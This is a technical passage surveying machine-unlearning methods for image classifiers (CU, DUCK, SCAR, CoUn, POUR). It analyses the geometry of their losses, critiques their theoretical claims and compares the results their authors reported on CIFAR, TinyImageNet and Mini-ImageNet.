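| 150° | Past the neighbour's centre | 1.50 | 0.45 | −0.50 |

CU pulls weakly where ordinary training has left the image and five times as hard at the boundary, which is about where the image should stop. The pull is zero at exactly 0 degrees, but any displacement starts the image moving, and it stops only at 180 degrees. If the image moves at a speed proportional to the pull, the 50 degrees to the boundary take 1.7 times as long as the next 60 degrees to the neighbour's centre. A stopping rule that checks accuracy once per round can easily miss the right moment to stop.

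DUCK's pull weakens as the image approaches the neighbour's centre at 120 degrees and reverses beyond it, so the image settles there even if the algorithm keeps running. The queue version of CU initially moves the image about twice as fast as the ordinary version, but both end at 180 degrees. At a temperature of 0.1, the queue version would stop at about 150 degrees, still past the neighbour, because the push away from the image's own class continues.

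With more classes, CU's resting point looks stranger. For C evenly spaced centres that average to zero, the other classes average to −c/(C−1), where c is the image's own centre. The step is then

−(C/(C−1)) c/τ,

which points straight away from the image's own centre and towards no particular neighbour. A truck that already leans slightly towards the automobiles will swing further that way, but only in passing. It ends opposite the truck centre, where its cosine with each of the other centres is 1/(C−1). For ten classes that is 0.11, or an angle of 84 degrees. CU is a mixing loss only if it stops early. If it ran to the end, the truck would sit in empty space, about equally unlike everything the model has kept.

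### The push when a whole class goes

CU's version for whole classes has no push, and the count |N| in its denominator adds nothing to the step. What remains is

−∂L/∂z = (1/τ) (1/|N|) Σ_a z_a,

a pull towards the average retained embedding.

This pull is weak when the classes are evenly spaced and average to zero. The average retained embedding then has length 1/(C−1), which is 0.11 for ten classes and 0.01 for a hundred. The step in the sample version was C times as long. The average of 128 random unit vectors typically differs from the true mean by about 0.09, so with a hundred classes the pull in any single batch is mostly noise, though the noise averages out over many batches.

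Real features usually don't average to zero. In a standard ResNet, each coordinate of the embedding is an average of values taken after the network has replaced negative values with zero, so no coordinate is negative and all embeddings lean in a common direction. If each of ten class centres has a cosine of 0.8 with that direction, the average retained embedding has length 0.80 instead of 0.11, and the pull is seven times as strong.

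It also moves the forgotten trucks to a different place. They converge on a point near the common direction, with a cosine of 0.80 to every retained class and 0.75 to their old centre, so they end up in the middle of the space rather than with the automobiles. Subtracting the overall mean from the embeddings before computing the loss would remove this effect, but only the weak pull would remain.

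### Drift in the retained classes

A dot product has two sides, and CU's loss moves both. For a single forgotten image z, the steps on the retained images are

−w_p z/τ for an image of the same class, and +z/(|N|τ) for an image of another class.

The total push on the same-class images is as large as the total pull on the others, but it is spread over fewer images. In a batch of 128 from ten classes, about 13 images share the push and 115 share the pull. The loss therefore pushes each retained truck image away from a forgotten truck image about nine times as hard as it pulls each retained frog image towards the forgotten image.

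These forces add up over the forget batch. In sample unlearning, if the forget and retain batches have the same mix of classes, the total force on a retained truck image is −(C/(C−1)) c/τ, the same as on a forgotten one. The contrastive term therefore pushes both out of the cluster equally hard. The difference between them comes only from cross-entropy, which CU applies to the retained images but not the forgotten ones. Here CU is closer to CoUn than the two papers suggest, since CoUn also disturbs the clusters and uses the labels to repair the retained part.

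CU can benefit from using each forgotten image more often than each retained one. With 500 images to forget from CIFAR-10, each round uses every forgotten image four times but draws only about 2,000 of the 49,500 retained images, so the force acts on a given forgotten image about a hundred times as often as on a given retained one. This helps only if the encoder can distinguish the two groups. If it has mapped all trucks to one tight cluster, a weight change that moves the forgotten trucks will also move the rest.

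The imbalance is worse in class unlearning. Each retained image moves towards the average forgotten embedding, and each forgotten image towards the average retained embedding. If the classes are evenly spaced and centred, the average forgotten embedding has length one and the average retained embedding has length 1/(C−1), where C is the number of classes. With ten classes, the loss therefore pulls the retained data towards the trucks nine times as hard as it pulls the trucks towards the retained data. On the circle, the sideways pull on a forgotten image at 10 degrees is 0.17, while a retained image at 120 degrees is pulled towards the class that is supposed to disappear with a strength of about 1.7. Forget accuracy cannot show which side moved, because it can reach zero either when the trucks move to the automobiles or when the automobiles move to the trucks and the head relabels the region.

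Cross-entropy has to hold the retained classes in place against this force. Write h_k for the head's weight vector for class k and p_k for the probability the model gives that class. Cross-entropy then moves a retained image of class y by

Σ_{k≠y} p_k (h_y − h_k).

When the model gives the right class a probability of 99%, the other p_k add up to 1%, so the restoring force is about a hundredth of what it would be for a badly misclassified image. The force grows only after the embedding has drifted far enough to make the prediction less certain. The head also learns during unlearning, so its boundaries can follow a drifting cluster. Cross-entropy then stops pushing the cluster back, even though it has moved.

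### Kinds of collapse

The literature uses "collapse" for several outcomes, some of them harmless or even desirable. One is the collapse of the forget set, in which the embeddings of a class's forgotten images all move to one point. DUCK aims for something similar by moving them to a centre, and CU's class loss has this effect when cross-entropy keeps the embeddings of the retained images fixed. This need not harm the retained classes, but such a tight cluster could reveal which images were forgotten.

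In merging, by contrast, forgotten trucks spread through the automobile cluster, which is roughly what retraining does to most of them. Merging becomes harmful if the retained automobiles also move, or if they lose features that distinguished them from other vehicles.

In dimensional collapse, the embeddings as a whole vary in fewer directions than the space has dimensions. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) demonstrates this with SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs. The embeddings had 128 dimensions, but some singular values of their covariance matrix were close to zero, so the embeddings barely varied in some directions. Pushing different images apart had kept the embeddings from collapsing to a single point, but it hadn't made them spread across all 128 dimensions.

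For a classifier, what matters is how many dimensions the class centres span. *Hard-Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning* (2023) counts class centres as dimensionally collapsed if some singular values of their covariance matrix are zero or orders of magnitude smaller than the largest. Even a perfect ten-class ResNet-18 meets this definition. Its embeddings have 512 coordinates, but ten centres can span at most nine dimensions, so most singular values are zero. After the model forgets the truck class, the nine remaining centres can span at most eight. Losing that one dimension is a normal part of forgetting a class, but losing more means that retained classes have become harder to tell apart.

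In complete collapse, every image has the same embedding. *Preventing Collapse in Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes (CLOP)* (2024) shows that the gradient of the standard contrastive loss is zero at this point, so the loss cannot move the encoder out of collapse. The paper extends the result to most losses based only on cosine similarity and derives a limit on the learning rate below which training avoids the collapse. The gradient of CU's sample loss is also zero at this point, because the two averages in its step become equal and cancel.

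Complete collapse is the global minimum of CU's class loss, not just a point where training can get stuck. The loss is lowest when every forgotten embedding has a cosine of 1 with every retained one, which happens only when all of them coincide. The CU paper's warning of "representation collapse" is therefore justified for the whole space as well as for the forget set. Cross-entropy rules out complete collapse because it still pushes each class in a different direction when all the embeddings are equal.

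### Losses with and without a floor

Gradient ascent, one of the oldest unlearning methods, trains the model to raise its cross-entropy on the forget set. This loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the right class, and it has no upper limit. It is 4.6 when p is 1% and 13.8 when p is one in a million, so it can keep rising long after the model has stopped recognising the forget-set examples. Each step pushes the embedding in the opposite direction to the cross-entropy step above. The push is small while the model is confident in the right class, grows to full strength once the model is wrong, and stays at that strength as training continues.

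DUCK's loss is a cosine distance, which lies between 0 and 2, and its sideways pull vanishes at the target. CU's sample loss also has a lower bound, log |P| − 2/τ, if the embeddings have length one. Without that restriction, the loss is unbounded below as well. In the circle example, it equals three times the embedding's horizontal coordinate plus log |P|, so moving the embedding left lowers the loss without limit. Lee and colleagues draw their method in a normalised space, but the printed formula uses plain dot products without normalising the embeddings, so an implementation has to add that step.

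A lower bound on the loss limits how far training can push the forgotten images, but it doesn't limit the damage to retained images along the way, because the forces on them are strongest well before the loss reaches its minimum.

### Removing a class under neural collapse

Neural collapse, described earlier, makes exact statements about unlearning possible. Its regular arrangement of class centres is called a simplex equiangular tight frame. For three classes, this is the arrangement on the circle above, and for four, the centres form a regular tetrahedron.

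Gao and colleagues use this geometry to show that a model can appear to forget without changing its embeddings. They assume collapsed features that stay fixed and let gradient ascent change only the head. The head's weight vector for the forgotten class k becomes −(1−γ)μ_k, where μ_k is the class centre and γ lies between 0 and 1. The other weight vectors move slightly towards μ_k. The embeddings of the forgotten images now point in the opposite direction to their own class's weight vector, so the model assigns the images to other classes. Contrastive and metric-learning losses can't produce this effect by themselves, because they don't depend on the head. The cross-entropy loss used with them does train the head, but only on retained images.

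Projection offers another way to remove a class. Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, delete the forgotten class's direction from every embedding. With v the unit vector towards the forgotten class, the new embedding is

z′ = Pz, where P = I − vvᵀ.

They prove that the remaining C−1 centres, rescaled to length one, again form a perfectly regular arrangement. For example, a tetrahedron that loses one corner this way becomes an equilateral triangle. Each retained centre v_i has a dot product of −1/(C−1) with v, so the projection turns it into v_i + v/(C−1). These vectors all have the same length, and their pairwise cosines are −1/(C−2). For ten classes, the cosine between retained classes goes from −0.111 to −0.125, so they move slightly further apart.

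On the circle, removing the class at 0 degrees projects every embedding onto the vertical axis. The other two classes land on opposite sides of the origin, and the forgotten class's centre lands at the origin, equally far from both.

Le and colleagues derive a two-part theorem from this. First, the projected model is Bayes-optimal on the retained classes, meaning no classifier could make fewer errors given how the features are distributed. Second, its predictions for forgotten images become uniform over the retained classes as the spread within each class goes to zero. The theorem assumes that the network is large enough to separate the classes, that its embedding has at least C−1 dimensions, and that it was trained on equally common classes with cross-entropy and weight decay, well past zero training error. It also assumes that the classes are round Gaussian clouds of equal width.

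Some of these assumptions are questionable. Le and colleagues justify the round clouds by the law of large numbers, but that law concerns averages and does not determine a cloud's shape. Real classes are often elongated, which is why SCAR was developed. Le and colleagues also compare the angles between the head's weight vectors with the ideal, and report that the mean angle matches almost perfectly. This is weak evidence for regular spacing, because any set of equally long vectors that add up to zero has a mean cosine of −1/(C−1), even if some pairs are close together and others far apart.

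Collapse on training images also does not necessarily carry over to new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that collapse did not occur on test images for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In several settings, stronger collapse on the training set coincided with worse test performance.

When the centres are unevenly spaced, projection affects some retained classes more than others. If the automobile centre has a cosine of 0.5 with the truck centre, deleting the truck direction removes a quarter of the automobile centre's squared length, while a class whose centre is at right angles to the truck centre loses nothing. The paper's test on image segmentation, where classes differ greatly in frequency, fits this prediction. Removing cats lowered the average overlap between predicted and true regions for the remaining classes from 77.5 to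 70.1, while removing bicycles lowered it only from 79.0 to 77.6.

The predictions are uniform only in the limit of zero spread. On the circle, a forgotten image at 10 degrees lands at a height of 0.17 instead of at the origin. If the head's weight vectors have length 20, its scores for the two retained classes are 3.5 and −3.5, and the model puts the image in the nearer class with 99.9% confidence. The spread has to shrink faster than the head's weights grow for the predictions to become uniform. Failing to reach uniform predictions may not be a problem, because the retrained model doesn't give them for trucks either.

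POUR comes in two versions. POUR-P applies the projection after the encoder and changes nothing inside it. On CIFAR-100 it reduced accuracy on the forgotten class from 92% to zero and left retained accuracy almost unchanged, at 77.65% against 77.69%. Anyone who has the encoder's weights can skip the projection, however, and recover the original features. POUR-D trains the encoder to produce the projected embeddings itself, by minimising

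‖z_new − P z_old‖²

over the forget set, where z_old and z_new are an image's embeddings in the original and the new model. This is a metric-learning loss with a separate target for each image, and under perfect collapse all the targets coincide at the origin. It has no retain term. Retained accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 73.44%, well above the 50.46% that gradient ascent left in the same tests.

Le and colleagues also claim that projection brings the features as close as possible to those of the retrained model. Their measurements don't support this for the forgotten class. They use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, here on a scale from 0 to 100. On the forgotten CIFAR-10 images, the original model scored 26 against the retrained model, and POUR-D scored 31. Plain fine-tuning on the retain set, which POUR-D doesn't use, reached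 63. On CIFAR-100, POUR-D scored 57, below the original model's 60.

The proof has a gap at the same place. It bounds the distance to the retrained model by a sum in which the forgotten class's mismatch has weight α. The main text defines α as the probability that the model predicts the forgotten class, which unlearning drives to zero. The appendix defines it as the share of the data that belongs to that class, which unlearning doesn't change. Under the first definition, the mismatch term disappears, but the forgotten trucks then count among the images with other predicted labels, and the theorem doesn't show that the unlearned model matches the retrained one on them. Under the second, the mismatch stays in the bound. The mathematics does establish a narrower but still useful result, that deleting one class's direction from an ideally collapsed network leaves the other classes' directions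 evenly spaced.

### CoUn's error bound

Khalil and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that CoUn makes more errors on forgotten images than on retained ones. It rests on a theorem from Huang, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Generalization of Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, which bounds the error of a classifier that picks the nearest class centre. If the centres are far enough apart, then

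error ≤ (1 − σ) + R.

The random alterations that produce the copies of each image can make at least a share σ of the images in every class look nearly alike. R is the probability that two altered copies of the same image have embeddings more than a small distance apart. According to the theorem, an image can be misclassified only if it is unusual for its class or if the encoder embeds its copies inconsistently.

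Khalil and colleagues argue that R is smaller for retained images than for forgotten ones, because the encoder trains only on the retained ones. They conclude that forgotten images cannot meet the retained images' bound and must therefore have a higher error. This doesn't follow, because a looser upper bound permits a larger error without requiring one. If the bounds are 10% for retained images and 20% for forgotten ones, the retained images could have an error of 8% and the forgotten ones 3%.

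The argument that R is smaller for retained images also has problems. It assumes that training reaches a region where small changes to retained images change their embeddings only slightly, with no such guarantee for forgotten images. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't prove it. The proof then takes an upper limit on the distance between two embeddings, based on how much the images differ, and treats it as the actual distance. This replaces each R with an upper bound, but one R can have a smaller upper bound than another without being smaller itself. Finally, the proof arrives at "less than or equal to", while the lemma it is meant to establish states "less than".

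Even if the argument were sound, it would reveal little about CoUn in particular, because it needs only an encoder trained on the retain set and not on the forget set, which is equally true of the retrained model. It also doesn't involve cluster collision, the mechanism that is supposed to make CoUn work, and the theorem in fact requires well-separated centres. The conclusion does hold in the experiments, which are the evidence for it. On CIFAR-100 with a random tenth of the data removed, CoUn's error was 22% on forgotten images and 0.03% on retained ones.

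The theorem is more informative about the classes that stay. For embeddings of length one and tight clusters, its condition on the centres is approximately

cosine between any two centres < 1 − ρ − √(2ρ),

where ρ measures how far the classes are from being perfectly compact and consistent. If ρ is 0.02, the centres may have a cosine of up to 0.78, an angle of 39 degrees. Ten evenly spaced classes start out 96 degrees apart. Huang and colleagues point out that in the limit of perfectly compact classes, any difference in direction is enough. Retained classes can therefore drift a long way towards each other before a nearest-centre classifier has to make a single additional error.

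## Results reported by the methods' own authors

The first tests of these methods appeared in the papers that proposed them. All used small images, and most used networks of modest size.

| Authors | Method | Data | Networks | What they removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotogni and colleagues | DUCK | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | Mainly ResNet-18 | One class, or a random 10% |
| Bonato and colleagues | SCAR | The same three | Mainly ResNet-18 | One class, or a random 10% |
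| Lee and colleagues | CU | CIFAR-10, SVHN, Mini-ImageNet | Four ResNets, ViT | One class, or 500 random images |
| Khalil and colleagues | CoUn | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | ResNet-18, VGG-16, ViT | A random 10% or 50%, or one class |
| Tran and Le | WSS-CL | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | A random 10% or 50%, or one class |

SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers. The results for DUCK, SCAR and CoUn are averages over ten runs, and those for CU's sample unlearning on CIFAR-10 are averages over five. The work on DUCK, SCAR and CU began in 2023 and 2024, and their authors report beating the state of the art at that time.

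### Removing a whole class

Fine-tuning on the retain set, the simplest alternative, already removes a class almost perfectly from these models. The table gives the accuracy that Cotogni and colleagues and Bonato and colleagues measured with ResNet-18 on test images of the retained classes. Each run removed a different class.

| Dataset | Retrained | Fine-tuning | DUCK | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
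| CIFAR-10 | 88.05% | 87.93% | 88.46% | 87.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.97% | 77.31% | 77.18% | 72.93% |
| TinyImageNet | 67.67% | 67.89% | 68.47% | 62.99% |

Fine-tuning and DUCK both reduced accuracy on the removed class to zero, but fine-tuning took about ten times as long. SCAR reduced it to between 0.6% and 2%, and lost about five points on the two harder datasets because it works without retained images. Gradient ascent, which doesn't use them either, did much worse on CIFAR-100, leaving accuracy at 62.84%.

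Khalil and colleagues found the task just as easy when they removed the trucks from CIFAR-10. Every method they tried, including fine-tuning, came within 0.04 points of the retrained model on average. A good score on this task is therefore weak evidence that a method is good.

Lee and colleagues also used CU to unlearn the dog class in CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 kept 85.79% accuracy on the other classes, compared with 86.96% after retraining. In a separate timing run, accuracy on dogs reached zero after about 60 batches. With the usual settings, CU makes about 316 weight updates before it first checks whether to stop, so most of them may come after accuracy on the unlearned class has reached zero. Cross-entropy seems to keep the retained classes in place quite well during those later updates.

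Mini-ImageNet was harder, and the cost grew with the size of the network.

| Network | Retrained | CU | Best rival tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 65.62% | 60.69% | 51.26% |
| ResNet-34 | 67.64% | 57.61% | 26.89% |
| ResNet-50 | 70.57% | 58.81% | 22.03% |
| ResNet-101 | 71.34% | 58.53% | 12.63% |

Lee and colleagues suspect that having many classes makes the decision boundaries more complicated. The pull on the retained classes, calculated in the previous section, may be another reason. It is 9 times the pull on the forgotten class with ten classes and 99 times with a hundred, as in Mini-ImageNet. Neither explains why the loss grows from 5 points on ResNet-18 to 13 on ResNet-101.

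CU still beat every other method in the table by a wide margin, but Lee and colleagues left fine-tuning out of the class experiments because they considered the specialised class methods already superior to it. Given how well fine-tuning did on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, it might well have beaten CU here too.

### Removing random images

Sample unlearning separates the methods better. Lee and colleagues removed 500 images from CIFAR-10, which is 1% of the training data.

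| Network | Test accuracy, retrained | Test accuracy, CU | Forget accuracy, retrained | Forget accuracy, CU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.68% | 81.86% | 85.30% | 81.69% |
| ResNet-34 | 85.48% | 83.53% | 85.12% | 81.50% |
| ResNet-50 | 86.44% | 84.80% | 86.86% | 83.20% |
| ResNet-101 | 85.98% | 86.75% | 86.11% | 85.34% |
| ViT | 73.28% | 62.02% | 73.40% | 59.67% |

On the ResNets, CU lowered test accuracy by at most three points. Fine-tuning gave nearly the same accuracy as CU on ResNet-18, with 81.68% on test images and 83.65% on forgotten ones, but it took 17 minutes, compared with 3 for CU and 43 for retraining. On the ViT, fine-tuning kept test accuracy at 73.08%, but the model still classified 96.43% of the forgotten images correctly. CU did make the ViT forget those images, but test accuracy fell by 11 points.

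The ViT also lost 13 points on SVHN, so the damage was not limited to CIFAR-10. One possible cause is memorisation. The original ViT labelled all CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 73% of the test images, so CU had to close a gap of 27 points, about twice the gap for ResNet-18. But on SVHN the ViT's gap was only 12 points and the damage was just as bad, so something about the transformer or its settings probably matters too.

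Lee and colleagues judge forgetting by an "unlearn score", the difference between test accuracy and forget accuracy, which should be small. The score has the same weakness as CU's stopping rule, because the difference can be small even when both accuracies have fallen. This happened when they removed random images from Mini-ImageNet. With ResNet-34, CU reduced test accuracy to 38.37% and forget accuracy to 37.20%, which gave an unlearn score of 1.17. The retrained model had a worse score, 2.33, although its test accuracy was 68.93%. The other three ResNets lost between 12 and 17 points of test accuracy.

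Test accuracy also falls further as the forget set grows. On CIFAR-10, it was 82.15% after CU removed 1,000 images and 76.39% after it removed 2,000. Retraining without the 2,000 images gave 84.95%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the number of images to remove should depend on how much accuracy loss the developer can accept.

The task in the DUCK and SCAR experiments was to unlearn a random 10% of the training data, which is 5,000 images for CIFAR. The table gives test accuracy first and forget accuracy second.

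| Dataset | Retrained | DUCK | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.13% / 84.56% | 87.81% / 87.28% | 86.14% / 88.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.27% / 76.87% | 76.66% / 75.72% | 73.23% / 75.63% |
| TinyImageNet | 63.45% / 63.24% | 67.55% / 67.24% | 61.35% / 66.51% |

DUCK's accuracies on forgotten and unseen images agree to within a point on every dataset, as they should. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, both are about three to four points higher than the retrained model's, because DUCK stops unlearning when its accuracy on the forgotten images falls to the original model's test accuracy. SCAR uses the same fixed threshold, but its test accuracy fell during unlearning, so on TinyImageNet its accuracy was still five points higher on forgotten images than on unseen ones.

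Whether DUCK's higher accuracy counts as a fault depends on the goal. Cotogni and colleagues introduced a combined measure, the Adaptive Unlearning Score (AUS), which compares the unlearned model with the original:

AUS = [ 1 − (A_original − A_test) ] / (1 + Δ).

A_original and A_test are the test accuracies of the original and unlearned models. For sample unlearning, Δ is the difference between the unlearned model's test and forget accuracies, and for class unlearning it is the accuracy on the removed class. For sample unlearning on CIFAR-10, DUCK has an AUS of 0.986 and the retrained model 0.950. AUS is a reasonable measure for someone who wants to keep an accurate model, but it doesn't measure how close the unlearned model is to a retrained one.

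In another experiment, Cotogni and colleagues used DUCK's loss to correct mislabelled data. They added a small red square to 200 car images and labelled them as trucks, then added the same square to 200 real truck images. The trained model classified 99.8% of cars with a red square as trucks. After they used the loss to move the embeddings of the 200 mislabelled images to the centre of the car class, the model labelled 98.0% of new cars with red squares correctly, compared with 97.8% for a model retrained with corrected labels. A metric-learning loss therefore works well when the developer knows where the embeddings belong, which is harder to determine in ordinary unlearning.

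### CoUn and the price of extra forgetting

Khalil and colleagues score each method by its average gap, the mean of its absolute differences from the retrained model in retain accuracy, forget accuracy, test accuracy and the result of a membership attack. Their method, CoUn, had the smallest average gap in all ten of their main comparisons, which covered five dataset-network pairs, each with 10% and with 50% of the data removed. Some of the margins were narrow. With 10% removed, CoUn's gap on CIFAR-10 was 0.25 and the best rival's was 0.30. The margin was wider with VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, where CoUn's gap was 1.31 and the best rival's was 2.15.

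CoUn adds a contrastive term to fine-tuning, so comparing it with fine-tuning alone shows what the term adds. The table covers removing a random 10% of the training data. "Excess" is forget accuracy minus test accuracy, which should be close to zero if the model treats forgotten images as unseen.

| Dataset and network | Test accuracy: retrained | Fine-tuning | CoUn | Excess: retrained | Fine-tuning | CoUn |
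|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.67% | 94.70% | 94.57% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 75.56% | 76.75% | 72.88% | 0.2 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 63.82% | 64.65% | 63.27% | 0.0 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 67.07% | 68.42% | 63.80% | −0.3 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 61.89% | 61.12% | 56.49% | −0.6 | 28.1 | 6.7 |

With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the contrastive term lowered forget accuracy by 5.6 points, which brought it close to the retrained model's. But it also lowered test accuracy by 3.9 points, so most of the apparent forgetting was a general loss of accuracy. The same is true of VGG-16. With the ViT, however, the term lowered forget accuracy by 26 points and test accuracy by fewer than 5.

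The average gap hides this trade because it adds up the four differences regardless of direction. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, ℓ1-sparse, a competing method that fine-tunes with a penalty on the size of the weights, had an excess of only 1.1 and a test accuracy of 74.95%. CoUn had a smaller average gap, 1.39 compared with 1.65, because ℓ1-sparse did badly on the membership attack.

CoUn's contrastive term often works better when added to other methods than in CoUn itself. With 10% of the data removed, adding it reduced the average gap of fine-tuning and three other methods on all five pairs of dataset and network. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, it reduced the gap of NegGrad+, which combines fine-tuning with gradient ascent, from 1.67 to 0.74, about half of CoUn's gap. NegGrad+ with the added term also reached a test accuracy of 74.52%, higher than CoUn's.

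Khalil and colleagues compared CoUn directly with CU in one setting, a random 10% of CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. CoUn's average gap was 0.25 and CU's was 0.61, mainly because CoUn did better on retain accuracy, test accuracy and the membership attack, by about half a point each. CU mislabelled 5.48% of the forgotten images, CoUn 4.12% and the retrained model 4.81%, so the two methods differed from the retrained model by nearly the same amount in opposite directions. These figures give little support to the objection that CU misclassifies far too many forgotten images. CU's test accuracy was 94.18%, half a point below retraining, and it needed less than half as much computation as CoUn.

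Tran and Le report that WSS-CL greatly improves forgetting with a negligible loss of performance. They measured the usual accuracies, the success of a membership attack and the running time. These measurements cannot show whether the forgotten images scatter through the embedding space, as Tran and Le intend, or form a separate cluster.

### Membership attacks

Cotogni and colleagues tested DUCK with the strongest attack, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which checks whether a model is more confident about an image than 128 "shadow" models trained without that image. The attack's AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack, was 0.617 for the original CIFAR-10 model in the random-removal experiment. DUCK reduced it to 0.506, and the retrained model scored 0.502. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of images outside the training set, the attack flagged 2.2% of the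 forget set in the original model and 0.1% after either DUCK or retraining. This is good evidence that DUCK's predictions for forgotten images resemble those for unseen images, though the attack uses only the model's outputs.

Lee and colleagues trained a simpler attack on the outputs of each unlearned model. The table gives the share of images that the attack labelled as training data.

| Network | Forgotten images: retrained | CU | Retained images: retrained | CU |
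|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 63.28% | 60.88% | 96.08% | 91.05% |
| ResNet-34 | 63.81% | 53.51% | 94.82% | 86.44% |
| ResNet-50 | 63.04% | 60.87% | 97.43% | 91.13% |
| ResNet-101 | 62.49% | 60.79% | 95.74% | 86.45% |
| ViT | 53.57% | 55.49% | 89.29% | 72.87% |

Compared with retraining, CU overshot by ten points on ResNet-34. The results for retained images are more worrying because the attack recognised fewer of them than it did in the retrained model on every network, even though they are still in the training data. On the ViT, the share fell from 89.29% to 72.87%. CU evidently changed how the model responds to retained images, which is consistent with the ViT's loss of test accuracy.

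### Removing parts of the losses

Cotogni and colleagues ran DUCK without each of its two terms in turn. Without the retain term, removing one class from CIFAR-100 left 60.24% accuracy on the other classes, compared with 77.18% for the full method. On TinyImageNet, accuracy on the other classes was only 15.86%. The results were worse when removing random images, because the forget term then disturbs every class. Test accuracy on TinyImageNet fell below 1%.

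Without the forget term, DUCK is a short fine-tuning run of 12 epochs. The CIFAR-100 model fine-tuned this way still correctly classified 39% of test images from the removed class and 98.93% of randomly removed training images. Longer fine-tuning eventually removes the class, as the earlier results show, so the forget term mainly speeds up class removal. It makes a much larger difference for randomly removed images.

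SCAR's distillation on unrelated images serves the same purpose as DUCK's retain term. When Bonato and colleagues removed the distillation, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 72.93% to 66.90% in class unlearning and from 73.23% to 18.83% in sample unlearning.

On CIFAR-100, SCAR performed about equally well with Mahalanobis and cosine distance. In the supplement, Bonato and colleagues repeated the test on TinyImageNet. For class unlearning, accuracy on the retained classes was 62.99% with Mahalanobis distance, 60.55% with cosine and 57.74% with Euclidean, with standard deviations of about 1.5 points. For unlearning random images, Mahalanobis and cosine were again nearly equal, while Euclidean distance reduced test accuracy to 49.20%. Accounting for the shape of a class, as Mahalanobis distance does, may therefore help in some settings, but most of the improvement over Euclidean distance comes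 from switching to cosine.

Lee and colleagues attribute CU's results in large part to its cross-entropy term, but the appendix to the conference version contains no run without that term. It also contains no study of the loss weights, although CU's results probably depend on them.

### Sensitivity to settings

CU depends heavily on the batch size. With batches of 32, each forgotten image has only about three retained images of its own class to move away from. In the main experiment, ordinary CU reached 81.86% test accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. Accuracy fell to 78.27% with batches of 64 and 72.90% with batches of 32. The queue version raised these figures to 83.38% and 82.75%, both above the result for batches of 128, so the queue may be worth using even when memory is plentiful.

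Contrasting each forget batch with more retained batches also helped. When Lee and colleagues ran CU past its stopping point, test accuracy fell and the gap between forget accuracy and test accuracy widened, which agrees with the calculation in the previous section.

The temperature seemed to make almost no difference. At temperatures from 0.007 to 70, test accuracy stayed within a tenth of a point of 82.15%, and the results for 0.7, 7 and 70 were identical to two decimal places. This is odd, because the gradient of the printed loss is a hundred times smaller at 70 than at 0.7. The code may multiply the loss by the temperature, as some implementations of supervised contrastive learning do. If it doesn't, the contrastive term contributed less to the result than its authors suppose.

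CoUn is more sensitive to its settings. Khalil and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 and half the data removed. A poorly chosen loss weight or temperature widened the average gap considerably, as did stronger image alterations. The best batch size was 256, as in the original training. For the main results, they tuned the weight between 0.1 and 6 and the temperature up to 0.3. A developer would find this tuning hard to copy, because computing the average gap requires a retrained model.

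### Measurements in the embedding space

Most of these papers illustrate their results with t-SNE or UMAP, which draw high-dimensional data in two dimensions. In the plots, the forgotten images usually look scattered and the retained clusters look intact. Both techniques try to keep neighbours together but do not preserve distances, angles or densities. Cotogni and colleagues also fitted a separate t-SNE to each model, so a cluster's position can't be compared between their plots. Plots like these can show that forgotten images have left their cluster, but not that the retained clusters have stayed where they were.

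Cotogni and colleagues went further and measured how densely each class fills the space. They reduced CIFAR-10 embeddings to the nine dimensions that hold 95% of the variation, which is also the number of dimensions that ten class centres can span. They then drew a sphere around each class centre, large enough to hold 95% of the class, and computed

density = number of images inside / volume of the sphere.

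In the original model, the class to be forgotten was about as dense as the others. After retraining, it was much less dense, and DUCK produced a similar drop. The result held over ten runs, each with a different class removed. This is evidence that DUCK reproduces one geometric effect of retraining. However, density is very sensitive to scale, because volume in nine dimensions grows with the ninth power of the radius. Stretching all the embeddings by 10% would cut the density by more than half without changing any angle, and DUCK's cosine loss doesn't control their length. Density also doesn't indicate where the forgotten images went or whether two retained classes moved closer together.

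Khalil and colleagues measured normalised distances from forgotten trucks to the centres of other classes; the figures for the original and retrained models were quoted at the start. After CoUn, the distances to automobiles, airplanes and ships were 0.87, 0.96 and 0.93. These differ from the retrained model's by 0.017 on average, compared with 0.033 for fine-tuning, which Khalil and colleagues count in CoUn's favour. But the original model's distances also differ from the retrained model's by 0.017, so by this measure CoUn overshot the retrained model's distances and ended up no closer to them than the original model was.

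### The same method in different hands

Several methods appear in more than one of these papers, and their results vary with who ran them. SCRUB, which uses distillation, is the clearest case. When Lee and colleagues used it to remove one class from Mini-ImageNet, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from about 68% to 50.20%. When Cotogni and colleagues removed one class from TinyImageNet, also with ResNet-18, accuracy only fell from 68.26% to 68.15%. Both datasets consist of small pictures from ImageNet, so the differences between them seem unlikely to explain the 18-point gap alone. Bonato and colleagues, whose paper shares most of its authors with the DUCK paper, mention tuning SCRUB's learning rate and number of steps separately for each dataset.

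DUCK's reported results changed between versions. Bonato and colleagues list DUCK at 71.57% for class removal on CIFAR-100, just below SCAR's 72.93%. The 2024 revision of the DUCK paper reports 77.18%, with the same figures for the original and retrained models. SCAR's claim to match methods that use retained images therefore now looks weaker.

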